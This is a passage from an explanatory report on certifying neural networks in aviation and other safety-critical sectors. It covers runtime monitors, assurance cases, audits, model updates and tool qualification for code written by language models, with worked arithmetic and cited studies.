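which is about the limit for a hazardous failure condition. The backup can also fail when the system calls on it. If it fails one time in 10,000, the total rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

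The multiplication is valid only if the second number is the chance of a miss *given that the network has gone wrong*. A low sun could spoil this if the network and the monitor use the same camera. In this invented example, the sun shines into the lens for 1% of flight hours:

| Conditions | Share of flight hours | Network errors per hour | Errors the monitor misses | Uncaught errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
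| Low sun | 1% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.025 |
| Everything else | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.01% | 0.00000005 |

Averaged over all flight hours, the network makes about one error in 1,000 hours, as before. If engineers inserted artificial errors evenly across all conditions, the monitor would miss about 0.5% of them. Multiplying these averages gives 5 uncaught errors in a million hours. The true figure is 250, about 50 times higher, because half of the network's errors occur in conditions where the monitor misses about half of all errors.

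Directly measuring how often a monitor misses real errors is slow. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, testers would need to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million flight hours, as long as testing the whole system directly to show the 10⁻⁷ rate, without multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate. A monitor therefore shortens testing only if engineers have some other reason to trust it, such as a proof that it works whatever the network does, or tests with artificial errors that resemble the real ones.

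Errors in the monitor's own code matter too. NASA writes monitors in a language called Copilot, and a compiler translates them into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code gives the same outputs as the original. The tool found several bugs in the compiler, including one that gave zero a positive sign. A monitor that checks which side of a limit the aircraft is on could easily depend on the sign of zero.

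### When the monitor would have to see

A monitor can check whether a steering command will take the aircraft off the pavement because it has a separate source for the aircraft's position. A camera network that detects other aircraft is much harder to check, because no envelope excludes the output "no aircraft ahead." To confirm that output, the monitor would have to detect aircraft itself, which is the task that required a neural network in the first place. Collins Aerospace raised this problem in its own presentation, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

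A monitor can check a network's answers directly in a few systems where the right answers are already known, but nobody has a table of correct answers for camera images. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a collision-avoidance system that consults a small table of corrections in flight before using the network's answer, so the table serves as the monitor. In an earlier version, the network agreed with the original advice about 95% of the time, and the corrections took up only 162 kilobytes, compared with 122 megabytes for the network.

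### Independent sensors

For the taxiing aircraft, the natural solution is to check the camera with other instruments. Boeing's main requirement for an experimental taxiing network called TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Collins built monitors for a taxiing network of this kind from three sources:

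- Satellite navigation, which it preferred when available.
- Conventional image processing that looks for the painted line, for use when satellite navigation was missing or less accurate.
- Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration, for use when both of the others were unavailable.

The team then trained networks badly on purpose. One learned only from morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors kept the aircraft safe by slowing or stopping it when they predicted that it would stray too far. The experiment shows that the design can catch a bad network, but not how reliably, because Collins gave no figures for missed errors or unnecessary stops.

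Each source also has a weakness. Image processing uses the same camera as the network, so glare or a dirty lens may affect both. Inertial sensors don't depend on the outside world, but their errors grow quickly. An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Satellite navigation is not always accurate or available, which is the main reason the aircraft needs the camera.

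In a later demonstration, which Cofer described in 2023, the monitor compared a neural network's avoidance manoeuvre with one from a conventional planner, using the position that the other aircraft broadcast by radio. The tests included a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. Formal analysis had also found a real defect in Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor that has the other aircraft's position can catch this failure, but it can't help with a glider that broadcasts nothing, which is where the camera would be most useful.

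### Checking the picture against known geometry

Even without another sensor, engineers can check whether a network's answers are consistent with one another. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite.

Their network marks the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates how uncertain it is about each. Software that knows the runway's real dimensions then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, works out where the corners should appear from there, and measures the mismatch. Four corners give eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, so two numbers are left over for checking. If the network's uncertainties are right, the chance that the mismatch score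 exceeds s on a good image is

e^(−s/2).

A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm in 1,000 images.

The researchers trained the network on about 10,000 images and checked it on 1,261 others. Its best versions placed the corners within a pixel on average. When they moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position, the scores were clearly separated from the normal ones. The researchers did not report a miss rate or a false-alarm rate, and 184 metres is a large error.

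The check depends on how accurately the network estimates its own uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues found the network slightly overconfident and suggested widening its uncertainties by about 20%. Without that correction, the threshold of 13.8 would produce about eight false alarms per 1,000 images instead of one. At ten images a second, eight per 1,000 would mean a false alarm about every 12 seconds.

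Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric check also can't detect a fault when the corner errors are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, those corners will fit a plausible position perfectly.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can instead use a detector to check whether an image resembles the network's training images. Such a detector might have flagged the afternoon images for the network trained only on morning ones. Some detectors use the network's confidence in its answer, and others compare its internal activity with patterns from training.

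Published error rates are far too high for aviation. The monitor in the arithmetic above missed only 0.01% of errors. ODIN, a well-known method that Liang, Li and Srikant published in 2018, was set to accept 95% of familiar images. In its most quoted test, on small photographs, it also accepted 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for the simple confidence measure it improved on. The unfamiliar photographs came from a different collection, and subtler changes are usually harder to detect.

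Rejecting 5% of familiar images is also impractical by itself, because at ten images a second it causes a false alarm every two seconds. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models a guard for TaxiNet that aborts only after several failed checks in a row. If false alarms were independent, requiring three failed checks in a row would reduce them to one every 14 minutes and add a fifth of a second of delay. But false alarms would tend to occur together, as the missed No Entry signs did, so the real improvement would be smaller.

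A more basic limitation is that detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting errors. A network may read a strange image correctly, and it may miss an aircraft in a picture that looks like thousands from its training set. Collins used its detector to help decide when the network could take over again after the aircraft had slowed or stopped. That limited role seems about right for present methods.

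### Why the network may not get a lower level

Under ARP4754, the aviation industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, engineers who split a function whose failure would be catastrophic between two independent parts may develop one part to Level A and the other to Level C. A Level C network might therefore seem acceptable in a Level A function if it has a Level A monitor and backup.

Standards bodies and researchers disagree about how far to rely on monitors and backup controllers. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance during design. The monitor and backup must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets, but the complex function need not have gone through the traditional assurance process.

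In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) accept most of the standard but reject this part. They want the monitor assured to a level that matches the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and never to a lower level than the component it monitors. They also say developers must still assure the network, because the combination may have hazards that neither part has alone. F3269 itself warns designers against using run-time assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design".

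EASA takes the stricter view for now and refuses to lower the network's level, and the arithmetic gives this some support. The ARP4754 rule relies on independence, which is difficult to show when both parts depend on the same information about the world. A poor network also triggers the monitor and backup more often, and either can fail each time. If the network's error rate rises tenfold, so does the rate of uncaught errors, even if the monitor is unchanged.

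The refusal is harder to justify where the monitor has its own reliable sensors and engineers have proved that the backup works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. A network that steers a taxiing aircraft under a satellite-based monitor is close to that case, at least while the satellite signal is available. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with EASA to work out what regulators should require. Boeing (2025) expects pilots to watch the system constantly, as they do an autopilot, so the pilot is still the final fallback.

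## Who audits and certifies, and what has been approved

With special permission, a company can try out automated taxiing on a test aircraft. To sell it for ordinary aircraft, the company needs approval from an authority such as the FAA or EASA. The authority approves the aircraft with the system installed rather than the neural network by itself.

Manufacturers apply for a type certificate for a new design, or a supplemental type certificate to change an existing one. Equipment makers can also ask the FAA to confirm that a device meets a technical standard order, a minimum performance standard for one kind of equipment. Whoever installs the device still needs approval for the installation.

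### How an aviation authority works

The applicant and the authority first agree on the means of compliance, the evidence that will show the product meets the rules. For ordinary software, the applicant can propose DO-178C. For a learned model, the FAA uses an issue paper, which records a technical question on a particular project and the agreed answer. EASA uses special conditions, extra rules for unusual features. EASA wrote in 2023 that it was already applying its AI guidance to certification projects in this way.

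The rules leave room for such agreements. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, told a conference that the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator" appears throughout the US regulations. Agreeing early also saves money, because a team that learns after two years of flying that the authority wanted pictures from other types of aircraft may have to fly again.

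Authorities then audit a software project, normally in four stages that cover the plans, the development, the verification and the finished product. Auditors read only a sample of the records. They might pick a requirement, follow it through the design and code to its tests, and check that someone dealt with any failures.

Checking a random sample of a project's traceability links is a good way to detect a careless team but a poor way to find a single mistake. If 2% of the links are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one bad link, and one who checks 150 has a 95% chance. If only one link in 5,000 is wrong, checking 150 gives a 3% chance of finding it.

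Authorities don't have enough engineers to check everything, so they delegate much of the work to the manufacturers. The FAA authorises certain engineers, many of them company employees, to make findings on its behalf. EASA approves design organisations, which must have their own engineers verify compliance independently of the designers. An employee can read every test log and question the person who wrote it, which a visiting auditor rarely has time to do, but the employee is paid by a company that wants the product approved.

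Delegation also works badly if the authority doesn't know what to ask about. An international panel that reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

EASA decides how closely to examine each part of a project based on the part's novelty, complexity and criticality, and on the company's record. A neural network is novel, so EASA may examine it more closely than ordinary software at the same assurance level. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA advises other authorities to work out what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and what they should leave to independent assessors. For a neural network, the authorities would need access to the training data and logs. An aircraft maker that buys a finished network may not have these, so its purchase contract should guarantee access to them.

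### Audits, tests and arguments

An assessor can audit how a team worked, test what it made, or examine its argument that the product is safe. Each is likely to find different faults, as the camera system that looks for other aircraft can illustrate:

| Method | What the assessor examines | Fault it could find | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process audit | Plans, file lists, training logs, problem reports | Near-copies of the test pictures in the training set | A network that detects only white Cessnas |
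| Product test | What the installed system does | No warning of a red glider | A failure that occurs once in a million hours |
| Examination of an assurance case | Claims, reasoning and the evidence cited | Nothing in the argument deals with balloons | Test results that someone recorded wrongly |

A process audit works much the same for a neural network as for ordinary code, because the auditor still compares what people did with what they planned. Product testing also changes little in principle, though it can't demonstrate very low failure rates. An assurance case is the easiest to adapt to a new technology, but the person writing it usually wants to show that the product is safe, so a good assessor looks for reasons the conclusion might be false.

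### An assurance case for a runway-alignment network

The FAA and NASA are considering a form of assurance case for software that existing standards don't suit. It is based on three Overarching Properties:

- Intent: the written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- Correctness: the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
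- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

A drone program that contained a forgotten shortcut for turning off avoidance manoeuvres could have the second property but would lack the third.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a hypothetical Level A system that keeps an aircraft's nose in line with the runway after touchdown. A team from General Electric's successor companies wrote the report for the FAA. The aircraft has three cameras, each connected to a small neural network. The networks estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose, and the flight management system uses these estimates to steer.

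The network is tiny, with an input image of 8 by 16 pixels and about 2,300 weights and constants. Its developers trained it on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway. In testing, its mean squared error was four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions.

The team began with a hazard assessment. Both a loss of steering and wrong steering could be catastrophic. The team then identified ways the network could contribute to either, such as giving a wrong answer when an image is slightly distorted, or giving no answer because a filter has rejected an unfamiliar image.

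To argue for Intent, engineers must show that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data suit the operating conditions. One of the team's sample requirements is that the network shall compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline. Another, meant to prevent errors on distorted images, is that the training data shall include all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks.

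An assessor would object to the first requirement because it doesn't say how accurate the angle must be, so a network that was always ten degrees out would arguably meet it. The second applies to the data, and a network trained on suitable data may still give wrong answers. Paul and colleagues describe the second requirement as notional and don't analyse its quality, though someone would have to in a real project.

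To establish Correctness, engineers must show that the network meets its requirements, both after training and when it runs on the aircraft's computer. The people who develop the network and those who qualify it must use separate data.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can inspect a network's weights and identify the parts that no requirement calls for. The team's solution is to list every way the network could contribute to harm, then show that each one is covered by a requirement on the network or on the equipment that uses its output. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no unrequired part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

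Some errors have to be caught outside the network, because a network that gives a wrong angle for an ordinary image has no other information to check it against. The team therefore required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But if the networks were trained on the same images, they may make the same mistake at night, and if even two give the same wrong angle, the system will not announce a failure. If there is no pilot, engineers must also specify what the aircraft does after the announcement.

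The argument also depends on the list of failure conditions being complete, which the team acknowledges is hard to prove. The report provides a template for a Level A argument but not the evidence to support it, and it isn't FAA policy. It leaves several questions for later, including how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether complex data are representative, and how to define an unfamiliar image so that a filter can reject it. People face much the same problems under the W-shaped process, though an assurance case makes them easier to find.

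### The Collins cruise-altitude advisor

The FAA has gone further with a much less critical function. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing power. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function is Level D.

Collins chose an easy case on purpose. At the panel Evans covered, Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, said that the function wasn't a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. Engineers could use the existing algorithm to calculate correct answers for comparison, which presumably helped.

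According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the company first sent the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure, including tools and settings
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the criteria for the advisory function

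The FAA and Collins then worked out how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules, and recorded their agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to equipment under several technical standard orders. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year, which is a long time for a Level D function, but most of the questions were new.

The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network even though the network was only a small part of a larger program. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to the agency's caution. Until the FAA has more experience, it expects AI to meet the same safety benchmarks as equivalent conventional systems. The only level below D is E, for which DO-178C has no objectives, so a lower level would have left the FAA with almost nothing to examine and set an awkward precedent for more critical systems.

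Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from the project that new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. This goes a little further than the facts they report. They report that the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance, but not that it has approved equipment containing the network. The result supports the case that Dmitriev and colleagues made for Level D, but it provides little guidance for Level C.

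The aerospace industry generally likes this approach. The *Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* from AIA, the US trade association for aerospace manufacturers, calls for regulators to start small, build on existing certification and add new rules only where there are gaps.

### Traffic detection

PilotEye is a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft, including gliders that don't broadcast their positions. Daedalean developed it with Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer, and the FAA and EASA have been examining it in parallel. It is the closest real product to the camera system used as an example above.

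Avidyne's founder once told Aerospace Testing International that the company was aiming for FAA certification that year, though the system's novelty made this uncertain. AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported in *Daedalean PilotEye* that the project had passed two of the four audits by 2025 and that the third was due to start that summer. It added that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation.

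Passing two audits normally means the authority has accepted the plans and examined samples of the development work. The remaining audits cover the verification results and the finished system, where a network is most likely to cause difficulty. AOPA also reports that the system performs worse as visibility falls, and that Daedalean was working on adding other sensors, such as infrared cameras.

Destinus, a Dutch maker of drones for civil and military use, completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs in January 2026. Destinus (2026) said that Daedalean would continue to support civil aviation, but Destinus's defence work may compete with PilotEye for engineers. No approval of PilotEye appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

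### Runway-overrun alerts

Many people expected the first AI approval to be for a runway-overrun alerting system, which warns pilots that the aircraft may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. These systems have a ready market. The UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, for example, requires one on large commercial aeroplanes that receive their first individual airworthiness certificate on or after 1 January 2026.

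Forecasts of the first approval have repeatedly slipped. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow it, in 2025, to certify an AI system that assists people, according to Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. Bezzecchi and colleagues later expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that runway-overrun alerting might come first and traffic detection second, within 12 months. Soudain later said that traffic detection might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

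EASA approved a runway-overrun system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, after Brazil's authority had approved it. Asian Aviation's *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (2026) calls it an energy-based system that calculates landing performance in real time. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) says it uses "predictive algorithms", which could easily be mistaken for machine learning, but neither article mentions a learned model.

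Conventional code can do this kind of calculation. In the simplest version, an aircraft moving at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

v² ÷ 2a

to stop. At 70 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1,225 metres, so the system should give a warning if only 1,100 metres of runway remain. A real system must also allow for wind, a wet surface and the time before touchdown. A learned model might improve some of these estimates, but Embraer's approval is not evidence that EASA has accepted one.

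Ryan, reporting on EASA's AI conference in September 2026, described proposals and demonstrations but no approval. It seems likely that neither EASA nor the FAA had publicly announced approval of a safety-critical learned model for civil aircraft by early December.

### Cars

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The national regulator can buy and test cars, investigate accidents and order recalls, but it doesn't approve the software before sale. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle. For fully automated vehicles, it examines the maker's safety documents and management system and has the vehicle tested.

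ISO 26262, the main standard for safety in car electronics, requires reviews of important documents, audits of the process and an overall assessment. At its strictest level, the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the product but can work for the same company. An in-house assessor has good access to records but is less independent than an outside body would be.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a computer that fails and applies the brakes. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers shortcomings that aren't malfunctions in this sense, such as a network that works as built but still misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI, including its training data and the argument that it is safe enough.

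UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, also called an assurance case. The standard lists many topics, and a developer who leaves one out must explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then examines the case. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and set different targets.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published its approach to safety cases in 2023. The company aims to show an absence of unreasonable risk from the car's equipment, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Waymo said in 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. Such an audit can show that a company has a sound process for building and updating its safety case, but it doesn't make the safety case public, and it isn't an official finding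 that the cars are safe.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices that pose more than a low risk before they go on sale. Manufacturers commonly develop device software under the standard IEC 62304, which has three safety classes. Class C, the strictest, is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. An assessor can examine the software's requirements, design, tests and problem reports, much as in aviation.

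The FDA can also examine how well a diagnostic device works on patients. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, the system correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it.

Those error rates would be far too high for most aircraft functions. They can be acceptable in medicine because the patient's eyes might otherwise go unexamined, and because doctors can measure the benefit directly. But a study of 900 people can't show how the software handles a camera that none of the clinics used.

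### Industrial plant and railways

Industrial safety systems generally follow IEC 61508 or standards based on it. Private certification bodies assess many components, and plant operators or their contractors assess the complete system. Assessors must be more independent when the potential harm is greater. An independent person may be enough at safety integrity level 1, but level 4 requires assessors from an independent organisation.

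The software part of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. The entry predates modern deep learning and concerns software that corrects faults, though people sometimes read it as a ban on neural networks. A developer who uses a technique that is not recommended can still try to justify it to the assessor.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more useful. It sorts AI components into three classes: those for which existing safety standards are enough, those that need extra methods to fill the gaps, and those whose gaps no known methods can fill. The two-unit network for vertical distance would probably belong in the first class, because a reviewer can check every weight. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to develop this work into requirements, guidance and worked examples.

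Railway software in Europe follows EN 50716, which replaced separate standards for signalling and trains in 2023. An assessor independent of the project examines the plans, development records and tests. A separate assessment body may also check how the company identified and controlled the risks of a significant change to the railway. As in aviation, an authority approves the train as a whole, and its software gets no separate approval.

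### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale, which checks that they meet the act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. A company that makes AI for safety functions in the supply of water, gas or electricity can generally do this assessment itself. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body includes the AI requirements in its normal assessment of the device.

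For aircraft, cars and trains, the act leaves approval to the existing authorities, but lawmakers have to take its requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, taking them into account is one purpose of the agency's current rulemaking.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses that the act itself lists, such as those in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. These postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

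### Changing a model after approval

The sectors differ on what developers must do before they release a retrained model:

| Sector | Who gives approval before use | What happens when developers retrain a model |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Aviation authority | They treat it as a design change and show which old evidence still applies |
| Cars, United States | No federal authority | The maker can release it, and the regulator can order a recall |
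| Cars, Europe | National authority | The maker checks whether the change affects the approval and, if so, applies to extend it |
| Medical devices, United States | FDA, for most devices above low risk | No new application is needed if the change follows an approved plan |
| Industrial plant | Varies, often a private assessor | Engineers analyse the effects and repeat the affected safety work |
| Railways, Europe | Railway authority | The company assesses how significant the change is and may need a new authorisation |

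In aviation, even moving an unchanged model to a different computer requires analyzing which evidence to renew, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the journalist Scerri that the company could periodically load an improved model into the aircraft. According to AOPA, Daedalean will test each update before mechanics install it on the ground. But Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, said on the panel covered by Evans that regulators and industry still had to define a way to update models without full recertification.

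US car companies can act much faster. In 2024, Waymo recalled the software on all 672 of its driverless cars after one of them hit a telephone pole, and fixed the problem with an update. No federal authority had to approve the update first, so Waymo could correct the fault quickly, but a company could also release an update that introduces a new fault.

The FDA's predetermined change control plan is the most developed compromise. In it, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

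Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model on images from new scanners, but require it to test each new version on 2,000 X-rays that the developers have never used. The company could release a new version only if the software found at least 95% of the fractures and did no worse than the old version on any existing scanner. To use the software for ankles as well, the company would need a new application, because the plan covers only wrists.

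The AI Act contains a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented for the first assessment don't trigger another assessment.

Aviation authorities could probably adopt plans of this kind for functions such as the cruise-altitude advisor, where engineers can test a new version thoroughly against known answers. A plan for a Level A camera system would be much harder to write, because it would need a test to show that the retrained model was still safe enough, and nobody has yet found such a test for the original model.

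## Reviewing source code written by AI

Many of the difficulties with learned models disappear if the AI is used only during development. A programmer can ask a language model to write ordinary source code, so that the aircraft runs a conventional program with no model weights. Reviewers can then read every line, trace it to a requirement and measure how much of the code the tests have run. Whether anyone also has to assess the AI depends on which of these checks the company wants to drop.

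### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers have long used programs to write and check other programs. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify such a tool, which means showing that developers can rely on it. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises both documents. Pothon (2015) explains in *Dissimilar tools* that developers need to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process DO-178C requires, unless they verify its output as fully as DO-178C requires.

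A tool's qualification level depends on what an error in the tool could do and on the assurance level of the software. TQL-1 is the strictest level.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It automates a check, and developers also drop or reduce a different process because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
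| It automates a check and nothing more | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

According to Rapita Systems, the strictest tool qualification levels require rigour close to that for Level A software. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the committee adapted DO-330's text from DO-178. A language model is therefore unlikely to reach TQL-1 or TQL-2, because its makers can't trace its weights to requirements.

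EASA applied the same principle to AI tools in its September 2026 conference paper. Tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their outputs. If an organisation relies on an output for a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. More detailed rules are still in development. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

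### Code, tests and reviews

Suppose a company uses a language model on the drone's collision-avoidance software, which is Level B, and the model writes this line:

`if track_valid and (too_close or converging) then command_manoeuvre;`

If an engineer compares each line of AI-written code with its low-level requirement, as they would a colleague's code, and testers run it, the model needs no qualification. The engineer who prompted the model and accepted its answer is in effect the author, so at Level B someone else has to do the review. If the company skips the review because the model is usually right, the model becomes a tool that could put an error into the aircraft, and it needs qualification at TQL-2.

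The model might write the tests instead. If an engineer checks every test and expected result against the requirements, the model again needs no qualification. If nobody does, a wrong expected result could hide a fault, and the model needs TQL-5. If the company also stops reviewing the code because the tests seem thorough, the requirement rises to TQL-4.

Finally, the model might review code that a person wrote. It needs no qualification if it only flags possible problems and an engineer still does the full review. If its approval replaces the engineer's, it needs qualification at TQL-5, the lowest level. Even at this level, the company would have to state which errors the model finds and show that it finds them. That is practical for a program that looks for uninitialized variables, but much harder for a model that judges whether code meets the intent of a requirement, especially if the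 supplier keeps updating the model.

Pothon points out that developers may be able to skip some testing of generated code if the code generator is qualified, but not if it is unqualified, however carefully they check its output. A company that uses a language model as an unqualified code generator saves typing and perhaps design time, but still has to do all the verification.

### MISRA's position

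MISRA publishes widely used rules for writing C and C++ in critical systems. It has separate guidelines for automatic code generation, by which MISRA (2025) means producing code from executable models, such as a diagram of an engine controller. eeNews Europe's *MISRA C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C* describes the generated code as code that no human reads or modifies, and reports that MISRA has moved its guidance on such code to a separate document.

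MISRA relaxes some of its advisory rules for code from model-based generators. According to Parasoft, which sells tools for checking code, companies can't apply these relaxed rules to unread code from a language model. Parasoft says MISRA holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, because language models lack the deterministic guarantees of model-based generators. Static analysis, peer review and unit testing are all mandatory.

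A program can follow the coding rules and still be wrong. If the model misplaced the brackets in the drone's line of code, for example, that line could still comply with every MISRA rule.

### How often AI-written code is wrong

*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) cites a study of SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, in which 7.8% of patches marked as solving their task failed the full test suite. It also cites a finding that 62% of AI-written server programs in another benchmark had bugs or security holes.

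Newer models do much better on a precise specification. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the original missile-defence program. Of these, 48 passed a screen of 200 random tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million further inputs. The average was 387 failures per program, and one program accounted for more than half the total.

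The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. In each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 of the million inputs. A fault this rare has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests, but a reviewer who knows some geometry could spot this one by reading the code.

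### Reviewers and volume

Careful reading finds many faults in human-written code, and there is no obvious reason it should stop working on AI-written code. The greater danger is that reviewers will have too much to read. Suppose a reviewer can properly check 500 lines a day and a programmer finishes 50, so one reviewer can keep up with ten programmers. If AI lets each programmer finish 500 lines a day, each will need a full-time reviewer, or the reviewers will have to skim.

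In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report heavier review loads, larger changes, and authors who take poor care of the code they submit. The paper cites a mid-sized company that ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The review load rose to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. In a 2025 study cited in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), developers resolved 73.8% of automated review comments, but changes took longer to close.

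In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 respondents (62.5%) said they had adopted deeper checks when reviewing AI-written code, such as running it themselves and trying unusual inputs, because it can look clean and still be wrong. An overlapping group of 119 (59.5%) wanted safeguards such as an explanation of the change, a record of which parts AI wrote, or a named human owner before they would start a review.

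These accounts describe workload and habits but don't measure how many faults reviewers miss. Most ordinary software companies can also merge a change after a quick look, whereas DO-178C requires records of the review. Those records would help an auditor notice an engineer who approved 5,000 lines in an afternoon, but not one who spent a week on them without concentrating.

### When the author and the checker share an error

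An AI reviewer could do some of the reading, but current models can find a fault and still approve the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. At its high-effort setting, the smallest model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches, though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the correct behaviour as something the instructions didn't require. An engineer would therefore learn more from the model's list of concerns than from its verdict.

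A deeper problem is that a model doing several jobs can repeat the same mistake in each. Suppose a high-level requirement for the drone says that another aircraft is too close at "less than 500" but accidentally omits the word "metres". A model treats the figure as feet and writes a low-level requirement in feet, code that follows it, and tests that require a manoeuvre at 499 feet and none at 501. Every test passes, every link in the traceability record is complete, and the tests cover every condition in the code, but the drone lets other aircraft get to less than a third of the intended distance before it manoeuvres.

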